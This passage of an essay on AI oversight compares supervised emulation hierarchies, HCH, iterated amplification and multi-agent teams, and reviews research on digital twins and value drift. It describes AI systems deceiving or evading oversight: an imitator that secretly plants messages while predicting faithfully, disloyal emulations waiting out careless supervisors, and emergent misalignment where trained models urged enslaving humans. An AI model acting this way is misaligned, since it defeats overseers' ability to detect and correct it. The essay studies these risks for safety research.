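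Zhang and colleagues also tried long reasoning problems made of parts that depend on one another. They compared GPT-5.2 working alone, working recursively, and working recursively with hints about how to divide the problem:

| Subject | Alone | Recursive | Recursive, with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26.0 | 5.6 | 32.0 |
| Computer science | 40.4 | 11.0 | 46.0 |
| Chemistry | 37.0 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
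| Logic | 53.6 | 86.7 | 99.0 |
| Chess | 36.6 | 93.0 | 99.0 |

In mathematics and computer science, the model did much worse when it had to divide the problems itself, but with hints it did better than it did alone. It could apparently solve the pieces and combine the answers, but had trouble choosing the pieces. This fits the sceptics' view that much of the work is finding the right questions. In logic and chess, however, the model found good divisions with little help.

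Models can learn to divide problems better. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on 1,000 examples of a larger one working recursively, and its scores on four unrelated tasks rose by a median of 28 per cent. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies models that learn to open a fresh context for each subproblem and return only the answer, so that each instance sees as little of the whole problem as one of Ought's workers did.

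### Teams and single agents

An agent here is a language model that works through a task in many steps, often using tools such as a web browser. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with small teams on six kinds of work, using nine then-current models. They gave each team the same total number of steps as a single agent, so each member had fewer.

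Teams did best at financial analysis. One member could study news and regulation, another could study a company's filings, and a third could study its operations, while a coordinator combined the results. Such teams succeeded 63 per cent of the time, against 35 per cent for single agents, a relative improvement of 81 per cent.

The teams did worst at planning in the computer game Minecraft, where every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than the single agents. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team had one member research the recipe, another check an inventory everyone could already see, and a third do the crafting. Only the third member's job was necessary, and the messages used up steps the team needed for the game.

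Averaged over all six kinds of work, teams did 0.3 per cent worse than single agents. Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent could do more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. As models improve, single agents will pass that mark on more of today's tasks.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a general reason to expect losses. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything that a single agent has read and worked out, and *M* the messages that a team produces from *C*. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, guarantees that

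I(*Y*; *C*) ≥ I(*Y*; *M*),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. An agent that has all of *C* could always write the messages itself and then do whatever their recipient would have done. At its best, it therefore makes no more mistakes than the recipient.

The argument assumes that the agent can make full use of *C*. In practice, models overlook things in long or confusing inputs, so a team that filters the material may do better. For example, GPT-5 failed to compare all the pairs in a long list even though the whole list fitted into its input.

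Tran and Kiela tested their argument on questions that require several linked facts, and gave teams and single agents the same reasoning budget. With 500 tokens (short chunks of text), single agents averaged 39 per cent and teams that divided the question into independent subtasks averaged 34 per cent. Single agents were best or statistically tied with the best at every budget except the lowest, 100 tokens. Some teams led at that budget, but as *PACE* (2026) points out, it cut off the reasoning of both teams and single agents.

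Equal budgets are a fair way to test efficiency. But a team that needed ten times the computation to do slightly better would lose most of these comparisons, and it could still be useful for iterated amplification, where the next model learns to give the team's answers with less computation.

Single agents also hand over work on long tasks. In many systems, an agent whose context is full summarises what it has done and continues from the summary. A relay player likewise compared taking over from strangers to returning to one's own project after a break. When Zhang and colleagues tried repeated summaries on the pair-comparison task, the score was 0.1, the same as for GPT-5 alone.

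*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) analyzes both problems together. It assumes that the chance of a step failing depends on how much text the language model has to attend to and how long it can think. Division leaves each worker with less to attend to, but information can get lost when one worker passes results to another. For very long tasks made of simple steps, division can work much better than using a single agent. The paper cites a system that completed a million-step task without error, which no single agent came close to doing. The system gave each step to a separate call.

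### What kinds of task divide well

Mathematical proof may be the clearest case of hard thinking that can be divided, because a mathematician can use a lemma without reading its proof. The lemma might take one line to state and thousands to prove, so one worker can tell another in a few words exactly what to prove. If the workers write their proofs in a language such as Lean, a computer can check each one.

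Barry Zhang, Tianyi Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describe how a team of 1,000 agents at the AI company Anthropic used these advantages to prove Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in 28.7 hours. According to the theorem, the equation *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. It had been open for more than 350 years when Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995. One agent led the team and split up the work for the other 999, which claimed tasks, shared notes and recorded finished work in a common database.

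This is strong evidence that a very large team can complete a long intellectual task, but the agents had much more context than workers in a tree of isolated questions. They also didn't have to find the overall plan, because Anthropic gave them 59 intermediate results to aim for, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route and 47 lemmas from an earlier version of the proof. In early attempts at that version, agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to a platform that linked each statement to the smaller statements it depended on, so that any agent could see which pieces were ready to work on.

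Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language model teams as distributed systems*, found that the benefit of adding models to a team follows laws that computer scientists already use for groups of computers, and that the structure of the task determines how large it is. The best known of these laws is Amdahl's. If a fraction *p* of the work can go on in parallel, *n* workers finish the job faster by a factor of

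1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *n*).

If workers can do nine tenths of a job in parallel, a thousand of them will finish it less than ten times as fast as one would, because the remaining tenth still takes just as long.

Amdahl's law assumes that someone already knows how to divide the job. Searching a large archive, checking a proof line by line and comparing every pair of entries in a list are easy to divide, and each piece can be explained to a worker in a few words. Designing a device with a laser in it has no obvious division, because the best solution to a problem in one part may lie in another part. Judging what a film critic thought can be just as hard to divide when the evidence is spread over the whole review.

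Some of the questions overseers most need to answer may be more like the film reviews than the proofs. In the nerve-agent factory example, each worker's task looked harmless by itself.

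## What the later proposals kept and what they dropped

Bostrom published his hierarchy two years before Christiano defined HCH. Both designs arrange copies of a trusted person in layers with a human at the top, though HCH has no police. The dates and written credits suggest that the two men developed their designs separately.

### Separate origins

Christiano was already writing in 2012 about a person who works with copies of herself. Bostrom (2014) summarises that construction in *Superintelligence*, a few pages before he describes the hierarchy, and mentions that the person could run "astronomical numbers of copies of herself" to help with her analysis. The documented influence is therefore Christiano's on Bostrom, and it concerns how to define a goal, not how to supervise anyone. Bostrom cites Armstrong and Shulman for the hierarchy.

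The people involved knew one another, so ideas may well have passed between them in conversation. In *Formalizing value extrapolation*, the post that announced his 2012 essay, Christiano says he wrote most of the essay while visiting the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed at Oxford. The essay takes the term "indirect normativity" from Bostrom, and Bostrom thanks Christiano, Shulman and Armstrong for long discussions of his book. Ought (2018) presented its plans for factored cognition at the same institute, when Christiano was on Ought's board.

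Neither Christiano nor Ought appears to have credited Bostrom's institution design in writing. Christiano and colleagues cite Bostrom's book once in their 2018 paper, on the danger of AI systems that pursue a simple stand-in for what people want, and they describe expert iteration as closely related to their method. When Christiano defined HCH, he credited Eliezer Yudkowsky with suggesting a recursive acronym and otherwise referred to his own earlier variants. In early 2015 an online reading group discussed Bostrom's pages on institution design in *Superintelligence 22*. One participant answered Christiano's doubts about how fragile an emulated mind would be, but nobody connected the hierarchy with Christiano's own structures.

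The layered copies are therefore best described as a shared idea rather than an inherited one. Saying that the later proposals "dropped" the police means only that their designs don't include them. Christiano probably didn't start from Bostrom's hierarchy and remove them.

### The designs side by side

| | Supervised hierarchy | HCH | Iterated amplification | Ought's human experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
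| Members | emulations, most of them enhanced | perfect imitations of one person | a person and copies of a trained model | volunteers, paid judges and staff |
| Source of capability | better minds | more copies | more copies, then training | more people |
| What passes down | orders, rewards, punishments | questions | questions | questions or unfinished work |
| What passes up | a full record of words and actions | answers | answers | answers or notes |
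| Life and memory | long, with memories intact unless a supervisor reverts the member | one question, then nothing | one question, though the next model learns from the answer | a few minutes per task, but the person remembers it |
| Last word | humans with root access | the person at the top | the person who combines the answers | the last worker, or a fixed rule for combining judgments |
| Undoing a bad step | revert the member | ask a fresh copy | return to an earlier model and train again | give the step to someone else |
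| Cost | up to twice the computing, for one overseer per two subordinates | about ten times more for each level, if everyone asks ten questions | about twice the computing, during training | probably more hours than one person needs |

Every design in the table begins with human judgement that people already have some reason to trust. The emulation hierarchy then alters the minds it relies on, so the project must re-establish trust after each enhancement. HCH never alters anyone, so its copies are exactly as honest as the original. Iterated amplification is in between, since the model changes in every round, but only by learning to give answers that a team has already given. Both Bostrom and Christiano prefer many small changes to one big one.

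HCH and iterated amplification also don't need a brain scanner, so Christiano's team and Ought could begin experiments in 2018. The technology for a hierarchy of emulations still doesn't exist.

The messages differ because Bostrom's supervisor wants to know whether a subordinate is loyal, while the person in HCH wants to know how many houses a flood would reach. She learns about her assistant's character only by accident, from an odd answer. Leaving this to chance makes sense if the assistant has no interests of its own. Bostrom's hierarchy includes policing in case that assumption is wrong.

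Robin Hanson would rely on rules and worry much less about values. In a passage that *Superintelligence 22* quotes, he asks readers to imagine that they have to leave their country and choose another. They would look for capable people, cheap goods and protection from theft, and few would consult a survey of the inhabitants' values. Hanson thinks people should choose future robots the same way. Once robots far outstrip humans, humans will resemble pensioners living on their savings, and they will most need a law that the robots also use to keep the peace among themselves. HCH relies on its members' values and has no law to enforce. Bostrom's hierarchy relies on both values and an institution that enforces rules, with the institution as a safeguard in case the values fail.

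The short lives of copies in HCH may partly make up for the lack of police. A disloyal emulation in the hierarchy could have years to find allies and wait for a careless supervisor. A copy in basic HCH has an hour, no memory of any earlier hour and no way to reach a copy in another branch, which makes her more like Shulman's reset workers than Bostrom's. Ought could only partly reproduce this isolation with people. The web app described in Ought's *Progress update* (2018) enforced the time limit on each participant, but its dashboard let them look up questions they had worked on before and chat with other participants. A trained model keeps the same parameters from one conversation to the next, so a hidden tendency can survive without any copy remembering it.

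Humans have final authority in both Bostrom's and Christiano's designs, but they use it differently. Bostrom's human can pause or revert any emulation but may understand little of the work the emulations do. The person in iterated amplification has to make the value judgments, such as how much risk of delay a city should accept in return for a cheaper tram line. But Christiano and colleagues expect that person's role to shrink. Once the model is sophisticated enough, she might let it choose the subquestions, and it could eventually help her weigh the answers too.

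Mistakes are easiest to undo in HCH, at least in principle, because a bad answer doesn't permanently change anyone. The hierarchy of emulations can restore one emulation without changing the others. A training loop has only one current model, so every copy shares its flaws. If the developers find in the fifth round a mistake from the second, they can return to the model saved from the first, but they have to repeat every round after it.

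The hierarchy and the 2018 experiments both, by coincidence, take about double the resources. Bostrom's project needs the extra resources to run its overseers for as long as the system runs. The experiments needed them only during training, to produce the answers the model learned from. Each answer took between three and ten calls to the model and to the program's imitator, and the researchers trained on it about ten times before discarding it, so producing an answer took about as long as learning from it.

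This makes a large difference over time. Suppose developers run four rounds of amplification with a million training questions in each, and each answer takes 11 calls, one to an imitator of the person and ten to copies of the model. That is 44 million calls. If learning from the answers takes as much computation again, the total is equivalent to 88 million calls. The finished model then answers any question in one call, whereas the tree of 11,111 copies would use 88 million calls on its first 8,000 or so questions.

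### The overseer changes places

In Bostrom's hierarchy, as in Armstrong's chain of AIs, every overseer is somewhat less capable than the agents it watches. Bostrom can hardly avoid this, because his overseers must not have the latest enhancement, and a successful enhancement makes the agents they watch more capable than they are.

Christiano tries to turn this round. At the start of the 2018 experiments the model answered at random, so anyone could have outperformed it. Afterwards the overseer was never a single mind but a team, which Christiano and colleagues describe as "modestly smarter" than the model working alone. If *c* stands for capability and training is by imitation, the intended order in each round is

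*c*(Aₙ) < *c*(Amplify(H, Aₙ)) and *c*(Aₙ₊₁) ≤ *c*(Amplify(H, Aₙ)).

The second inequality means that the new model is no more capable than the team that trains it. The person then works with copies of the new model, and together they form a team that is again more capable than the model.

If an answer from A₂ represents 111 hours of work, as in the earlier arithmetic, a person with ten copies of A₂ can draw on

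1 + 10 × 111 = 1,111 hours.

She is therefore in a good position to judge an answer from one copy. However, nearly all of her advantage comes from copies of the model whose successor she is training, which supply 1,110 of the 1,111 hours. Bostrom's review panel is weaker than the emulations it studies, but it is independent of them because its members never had the enhancement. Christiano's team is stronger because it includes copies of the model, but it loses much of that independence as a result.

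An example in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions* shows why Christiano wanted a stronger overseer. An AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse because they don't understand it. If they always refuse, they permanently give up a large range of things the AI could have done for them.

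The tools Bostrom gives the supervisor would help establish whether the engineer who designed the accelerator was loyal, but not whether the accelerator would work, since even a loyal engineer can be wrong. An amplified overseer would give the argument to copies of the model, asking one to check a calculation and another to look for a missing safety system, and would judge the design from their answers. She might learn a good deal about the accelerator without learning anything about why the model proposed it. The two designs therefore complement each other more than the change of position suggests, although whether the stronger overseer can do her job depends on how well the checking can be divided among the copies.

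Christiano came closest to Bostrom's arrangement in 2012, in the discussion below *Formalizing value extrapolation*, where he pictured his emulations watching the AI and rewarding it. But even then, their unlimited computer would have made these judges far more capable than the AI in the real world.

Rewards may also return in iterated amplification, since its designers expected many applications to need training on scores. A low score changes the model's parameters directly, whereas a punishment in the hierarchy gives the emulation a reason to behave differently without altering its mind, so it works only if the emulation dislikes being punished.

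### Harm to the members

If the members of the hierarchy are emulations of people, they may be able to suffer like people. Bostrom calls wrongs done to minds inside a computer "mind crime", and he counts the risk of it as a drawback of his design. As safeguards, he proposes that the project use only emulations that volunteer and let each withdraw at any time. The project would store those that withdrew and commit to restarting them in much better conditions once the dangerous period was over. The others would live in comfortable virtual surroundings with plenty of time for sleep and recreation.

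Storage matters because an emulation can be stopped without being erased. Bostrom suggests in a note that a pause may be no more serious than sleep, while a permanent stop may be like an endless coma. A promise to restart the emulation is supposed to turn a permanent stop into a pause. Elsewhere he considers running digital people again in happier circumstances to make up for unjust suffering, and compares this to the afterlife in religious answers to the problem of evil.

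The safeguards fit awkwardly with the rest of the hierarchy. Bostrom insists that the right to withdraw must be genuine, so nobody may give an emulation an artificial fear of being halted or interfere with its ability to weigh its options. But supervisors can directly control a subordinate's emotions, and a project that kept this tool would have to prove to its volunteers that it was not using it to make them willing to stay. Copies of one person would also tend to have the same reasons for leaving, so the project could lose a large part of its workforce at once.

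Another weakness of consent is that a project could select for it. *Superintelligence 18*, the reading group's notes on an earlier chapter, points out that digital workers might live much like slaves and that employers might select them for liking it. A project could interview a thousand candidates and copy the one who agrees to everything. This would satisfy Bostrom's condition, since no one would have tampered with that person's mind, but it is doubtful that the agreement would give much protection.

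Good treatment would also cost money. Bostrom thinks a rich project without close rivals could afford it, but one in a tight race might not be able to unless it was sure its competitors were paying for it too.

HCH run on emulations would raise the problem in another form. Answering one question about a sea wall would mean creating 11,111 people and ending each of them after an hour's work, though none of them would be in a labour camp. Christiano's definition avoids this because nobody has to run the copies, and the same defence applies to his 2012 construction. One reader still worried about the person in the 2012 construction, comparing her to a kidnap victim who must spend her life in a box deciding whether to cure someone of cancer. The reader suggested that after ten years she might be mentally ill, or give the wrong answer out of spite.

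Christiano answered that she would have unlimited computing power and would probably begin by making herself an extremely pleasant place to work, with company. He added that anyone in her position would soon realise she was hypothetical, which might change her views about how much hypothetical people matter. This defence depends on her staying hypothetical. Another reader pointed out that an AI could in principle reason about her output without running the program, but in practice it might have to run it, which would create the people the definition had only described.

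Iterated amplification replaces the emulations with a trained model, which removes the clearest form of the worry. The model has no childhood, no family outside the computer and no brain that works like a human one. The finished system also answers in one step, without a tree of short-lived workers. But it is harder to tell whether a trained model deserves moral consideration. Bostrom argues that emulation research might involve fewer moral violations than AI research, because people are more likely to notice when a mind that resembles their own deserves consideration. He points to the reinforcement learning agents that programmers create every day and expose to unpleasant stimuli. Those agents were presumably too primitive to matter morally in 2014, but he asked how anyone would know when to stop.

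It is especially hard to tell whether a model suffers if it was trained to imitate people. When an emulation begs its supervisor to stop, the plea has the same kind of cause as it would in a person. But a model trained on a person's answers may write the same words only because it predicts that she would have written them. Its plea is therefore weak evidence that it suffers, and statements of contentment from a model trained to sound content are equally weak evidence that it does not.

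Anthropic has nevertheless adopted measures that resemble two of Bostrom's safeguards. In August 2025 it gave two of its Claude models the ability to end conversations with persistently abusive users, while stating that it was highly uncertain whether the models have any moral status. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the parameters of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, and to interview each model about its preferences before retiring it. Anthropic could therefore run an old model again, but it did not promise to, whereas Bostrom wanted to promise his emulations that they would be run again.

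Volunteering is harder to transfer from emulations to trained models. A person can decide before she is scanned whether she wants copies of herself to do this work. A copy may later disagree, but someone with the same values has at least considered the question. Developers can ask a model only after they have trained it, and the training will have shaped its answer.

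## Would a copy of a person keep that person's values?

Anyone who relies on copies of a trusted person expects them to share her values. But Bostrom thinks the first emulations would probably be somewhat distorted, and every imitator developers can train today makes mistakes. Misremembering a street name is harmless, but a copy that has lost her reluctance to deceive people is no longer the person its makers chose to trust.

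### The exchange of 2015

Christiano's 2012 construction defines an AI's goal by what a hypothetical person would decide. Part of its appeal was that researchers would only have to describe a person, and her values would come with her. *Human Minds are Fragile*, a forum post from early 2015, objects that small physical changes to a brain can change how a person thinks. A small dose of LSD can convince people that they can fly, and losing part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead, can make them alarmingly willing to harm one person for the greater good. If such changes can alter moral judgement, a slightly wrong description of a brain may describe someone with different morals.

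The post overstated some of its evidence, including a claim that a little magnetic interference with the amygdala could produce a would-be serial killer. One commenter pointed out that amygdala damage could be common among serial killers even if few people with such damage kill anyone. Another agreed that magnetic pulses can make a finger twitch or briefly stop someone from speaking, but added that scientists are still bad at predicting what a brain injury will do to a particular person. This should worry anyone who wants to build copies, because unpredictable changes of character are harder to test for.

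Christiano replied in the comments that fragility should make a person easier to specify. A model with a small error will predict her behaviour badly, so observations will quickly rule it out. He noted that randomly changing bits in a computer's memory would also ruin the computer, but that this doesn't make an intact computer harder to predict.

His argument can be put in numbers. Suppose one model describes the person correctly and another has a flaw, and researchers compare both with her real answers *y*₁, *y*₂, … to questions *x*₁, *x*₂, …. The answers multiply the odds in favour of the flawed model by

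Π p_flawed(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*) / p_correct(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*).

If the flawed model typically assigns her real answers 90% of the probability that the correct model does, then after a hundred answers its odds relative to the correct model fall by a factor of about 38,000 (1/0.9¹⁰⁰).

Christiano also thought that nobody should use a model of a mind to specify values directly, and that it would be better to aim for an instruction such as "do whatever it is that people want". Following that instruction would mean asking people when the time comes, and an AI with a rather poor idea of what they want could still see that it should ask. The copy would then need to preserve much less of the person, although it must still want to ask and be willing to accept the answer.

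A week later the post's author responded in the online reading group on Bostrom's book, during its discussion of institution design. The author argued that brains are robust against the problems animals meet, such as ageing, internal bleeding or hunting in unfamiliar places, but that evolution had no reason to protect minds against the changes software allows, which no animal has ever undergone. It would take a few rounds of automatic translation to turn a treatise on morality into one on immorality, but a pill or two might change Gandhi's mind about pacifism.

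The author then listed ways copying could fail. A team that scans a brain might record it at the wrong level of detail, or fail to connect the emulation properly to its senses and its means of acting. A team that instead fits a model to a person's behaviour might get one that works quite unlike a brain. That model could match everything the team had observed and still diverge from the person once its surroundings or its inner structure changed. The author would be much less comfortable switching on such a model than an emulation based on a brain.

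If two models give the same probability to every answer the researchers collect, each factor in the product above equals 1, and more answers of the same sort will never distinguish them. Christiano's reply therefore covers only flaws that affect behaviour in the situations observed. Nobody in the exchange could say how many other flaws there might be. The warning about tampering applies mainly to Bostrom's hierarchy, which deliberately modifies its emulations. HCH does not modify its copies, but it puts them in surroundings the original person never experienced.

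### Imitators that are wrong on purpose

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, returned to the problem in a 2018 critique of iterated amplification. He thought a perfect imitation of a decent person would be very valuable. Developers can usually check whether an AI's work has the property they want, but not whether it also has properties they don't want. For example, they can run a program to see whether it solves a Rubik's Cube, but it is much harder to make sure it doesn't also use the computer's memory to send out mobile-phone signals. A perfect imitation of someone who would never hide a transmitter in a program would not hide one either.

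Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could achieve perfect imitation, so he asked how quickly this guarantee would disappear as the imitation got worse. He thought the answer depended on the kind of error. If an imitator behaved exactly like Christiano but with an IQ five points lower, and its makers knew this was the only difference, they could still be fairly confident it would not hide a transmitter. If they knew only that people could not tell it from a human, they would have no such guarantee, because it could have any harmful trait that its judges could not detect.

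He also argued that a good imitator would have to be more capable than the person it imitates. A Go program that could beat the Japanese master Shusaku would be easier to build than one whose play a scholar could not tell from his. A person is much cleverer than a pocket calculator but needs pencil and paper to imitate one. Developers who wanted a near-perfect copy of a trusted person might therefore first have to build a system cleverer than any human, without yet knowing how to make it safe.

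Such a system might predict the person faithfully almost all the time and occasionally insert a message of its own. Yudkowsky worked out how long it would take to expose this by comparing its predictions with her real answers. Suppose the system takes one millionth of the probability away from her likely answers and gives it to messages it wants to plant. Each real answer then multiplies the odds in favour of this system by only

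1 − 10⁻⁶.

A million answers with no planted ones among them would reduce the odds of the hypothesis that one in a million is planted only to 37 per cent of their starting value. Reducing those odds to a thousandth would take about seven million answers, and in the scheme under discussion a person has to think for a whole day to produce each one. At a rate of one in a million, a structure whose members exchanged a quadrillion messages would contain about a billion planted ones.

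Christiano guessed that better mathematics could reduce this to a small, fixed number of answers for each bad predictor. But the scheme also involved running and comparing perhaps a million predictors, and he had become pessimistic about that. He agreed that a system a million times slower than its competitors would be useless, and thought even one ten times slower was almost certain to fail.

He also agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said his approach did not rely on it. He hoped to train imitators that make plenty of mistakes but don't pursue harmful aims of their own. A more capable overseer would examine both a model's action and how the model arrived at it, and other techniques would look for situations in which the model might behave very badly. He wrote that if someone convinced him that either kind of check was impossible, he would be largely convinced that he was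 "doomed". In 2015 he had expected that a wrong copy could be detected from its predictions, but by 2018 he also wanted to look inside the model.

### An hour alone with a strange question

Even a perfect copy may judge badly if her situation is very different from the original's. People normally make difficult decisions among friends and colleagues who can object, and they can often wait until the next day. A copy in HCH has an hour to answer, with only other copies of herself for company, and she may receive a question that nobody has considered before.

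Wei Dai, who has written about AI alignment, argues that designers should not assume that human beings are safe components, because people's moral instincts formed in a narrow range of circumstances and are unreliable outside it. For example, Dai imagines someone who plays a game on a very powerful computer and finds that it has accidentally evolved a species of seemingly sentient creatures. Neither switching off the game nor leaving it on is obviously the cautious choice, since the first might be a terrible wrong and the second might waste resources that could do far more good elsewhere.

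Another participant in the discussion trusted instinct more than reflection, because a gut feeling might be all that stops someone whose grand theory of society implies that a whole class of people should be killed. Dai came to think that instinct and reflection should check each other. HCH could weaken both checks. An hour gives a copy little time to reflect on an unfamiliar moral question, and if she sees only a harmless-looking part of a plan, like the workers in the nerve-agent factory, her instincts have nothing to react to.

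Dai also thought that emulated people could be safer than real ones if they lived in familiar, supportive surroundings with company and were protected from manipulation. One reader objected that people who live apart from the world may miss something important. The reader gave the example of the writer Christopher Hitchens, who considered waterboarding acceptable for interrogating prisoners until he underwent it himself. Christiano replied that an idealised person could choose any experience she thought would improve her views. This works for the person in his 2012 construction, who has as much time as she likes, but a copy with one hour can only read about most experiences.

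In a later discussion, a defender of methods like HCH objected to the picture of an isolated person, saying that the training answers would come from real people who could discuss difficult cases with colleagues. The developers would ask them about the kinds of question that matter, watch for questions that seemed to manipulate them, and require few value judgements from any one of them. This is a good reply for a project that trains a model on such answers, but a weaker one for the formal definition of HCH, in which the person has only her copies to consult.

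Someone who knows she is a copy might also behave differently. Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, conjectures that an agent which knows its operators can save, duplicate and restore it will in the long run behave less like a person whose actions have permanent consequences. People are careful with promises partly because they have to live with having broken them. Brunet has not tested the conjecture. It applies only to long-run behavior, so it matters most for Bostrom's long-lived emulations, whose supervisors can revert them at any time. A copy in HCH who expects to exist for only an hour also has little to lose, though she may still care about the person who asked the question.

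### How well language models imitate individuals

Nobody can yet test an emulation of a person, but researchers have tested a much cruder imitation, often called a digital twin. They give a language model a large amount of information about someone and ask it to answer as that person would.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, based their twins on two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. They originally reported that the twins were 85 per cent as accurate on a large social survey as the participants were when they answered the same questions again two weeks later. They have since revised the study, using Claude Opus 5.5 as the model and adding each person's answers to other survey questions:

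| Source of the answers | Share that match the person's own |
|---|---|
| Always the most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Twin that knows only demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Twin with the interview | 69.4% |
| Twin with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

The best twins are therefore about 92 per cent as accurate as the people themselves. But by the same measure, a program that always gives the most popular answer reaches 75 per cent, so a figure like 85 per cent is less impressive than it sounds. The extra information did make the twins more individual. Park and colleagues found that the best twins agreed with their own person 73 per cent of the time and with a model that had no information about that person 64 per cent of the time.

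The twins did much worse in games played for real money, where participants had to decide how much to share and whom to trust. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best-informed twins were off by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.28 for simply guessing the average choice and 0.21 for the participants' own earlier choices. The interviews and surveys did not help, and the twins still tended to maximise their own earnings more than real people did. Someone who wants to put a copy in charge of other agents has more reason to care about the games than the surveys, because the games show what people do when generosity costs them money rather than what they say about themselves.

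*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports a harder test, made up of 19 new studies that measured 164 outcomes. Each twin was a model given one person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the twins scored 0.748. The same model without personal information scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. The average correlation between people and their twins was only 0.20, so the twins predicted differences between people poorly. Their answers were also closer to the uninformed model's answers than to those of the people they were supposed to imitate.

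The errors often went in the same direction. Compared with the answers of the people they imitated, the twins' answers showed more trust in others, more willingness to pay taxes for healthcare and more acceptance of algorithms that make hiring decisions. They also reflected facts that those people did not know. A copied overseer with such errors might seem kinder and better informed than the original, so people could easily overlook that it was not a faithful copy. Copies of different people would also share some errors, because they would all be biased towards the underlying model's usual answers.

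One result closely resembles the rejoinder from 2015. People tend to keep a preselected option, which psychologists call the default effect. The twins showed this effect strongly in a classic experiment but not in a newly designed one. Peng and colleagues think the model's training data probably included descriptions of the classic experiment. A researcher who ran only that experiment would have concluded that the twins shared the tendency.

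Peng and colleagues also tried several other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and none was much better. Park and colleagues, however, found that most of the distortions they measured were about half as large in twins built from both interviews and surveys as in twins built only from demographic facts. Their twins also answered questions from an established survey, on subjects that the interviews often touched on, whereas Peng's faced many new situations. Copies in a large structure would probably face both familiar subjects and new situations.

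Neither study is a full test of imitation learning as Christiano imagines it. The main twins were general-purpose models given a description of a person, without training on thousands of her answers. The results show how well a copy can do with a few hours of someone's time, and developers willing to spend years on one person might do much better. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) points out that accuracy on questions held back for testing does not show how far a twin could replace further questions to the real person. Developers who wanted to use a copy would need to know this, because they would want its judgement in cases where they could not ask her.

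Brunet adds that the existing evidence comes from questionnaires and short conversations, while a spouse might notice differences over months that a stranger would miss. Brunet's standard is that the copy should differ from the original only in ways the original herself might have changed. It would be wrong to demand that the copy always do what the original does, since the two will have different experiences.

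### Training that changes more than intended

Training can also give a model a character that its developers did not set out to teach. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, for example by giving malicious advice or declaring that AI should enslave humans. This effect, which the researchers called emergent misalignment, did not appear when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security. The models had apparently picked up what the examples implied about the intentions of whoever wrote the code.

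It therefore matters what a person's answers reveal about her. One critic of HCH worried about people who give training answers while believing that different answers would do more good. If they hide this to keep their place on the project, a model trained on their answers might learn to conceal its own aims. The defender who had objected to the picture of an isolated person replied that the developers could notice systematic differences between what they wanted and what the workers did, and coach the workers. He also expected most such errors to be too minor to add up to large-scale, purposeful misbehaviour.

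The experiments on insecure code show that training a model on a narrow set of examples can change its behaviour far outside the subject of those examples. They do not settle whether an honest person's answers would have the same effect, because the examples in the experiments were plainly harmful and that person's answers would not be. Developers who train a model on one person's answers about transport design would still have to test it on much more than transport design.

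### The case for copying people anyway

Some researchers still think copying a person is the most promising way to align an AI. The 2025 post *Alignment as uploading with more steps* argues that an emulation and its original may be the only known example of near-perfect alignment between a more capable agent and a less capable one. The author expects a typical emulation, if treated decently, to care at least a little about its original and protect her, and expects a few people's emulations to be almost perfectly loyal.

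The author also suspects that there is no other way to do it. An AI that has to work out what someone would want in a huge variety of situations needs a better and better model of her, which might eventually have to be an emulation. On this view, developers who try to teach an AI a person's preferences are already copying her, only slowly and indirectly.

The post takes Yudkowsky's worry about clever imitators seriously. A simulation of a person can produce a plausible answer by running once. But imitation learning scores a model on the probability it assigns to the person's real answer, and calculating that probability can be much harder than producing one answer. Training might therefore produce a very intelligent predictor that only plays the part of the person.

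The difficulty disappears if the information available to the model fully determines what she will do next, because a single run of the simulation then also gives the prediction. The author therefore suggests giving the model recordings of her brain activity. At first these would nearly reveal her choice, and the developers would gradually replace them with older recordings so that the model had to compute more of her thinking itself. The author also suggests training the model from scratch instead of adapting a large existing one, so that a failure would probably not leave the developers with a system much cleverer than a person. This might also avoid the bias towards a general model's usual answers that Peng and colleagues found in their twins.

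According to the author, the hardest part would be arranging the training so that the model never has to predict anything about the world beyond the person. The method would also be much less efficient than ordinary training, so it might have no chance of keeping up with more dangerous research unless that research paused.

One reader of the post described meeting a chief executive who was charming but seemed to give other people no moral weight, and pointed out that a perfect copy of such a person would be dangerous. Once the technology had been well tested, the author would copy more than ten people, and eventually perhaps everyone, so that the others could band together against anyone who turned out badly.

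Another reader doubted that even a perfect copy of a good person would keep the same values. The reader's own values had changed in ten years, and a copy that ran much faster would change sooner. The author replied that people usually endorse the changes in their values. The reader thought this was mostly because people judge those changes by their current values.

An emulation has an advantage over a person who grows older, because its original may still be alive and able to object if its values change. Nobody can ask a person's younger self for the same judgment. However, the original would have to keep up with the changes. If the emulation ran a thousand times faster than she did, it would go through nearly three years of experience for every day she spent deciding whether she still approved of it.

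## Do errors and corruption spread through the structure?

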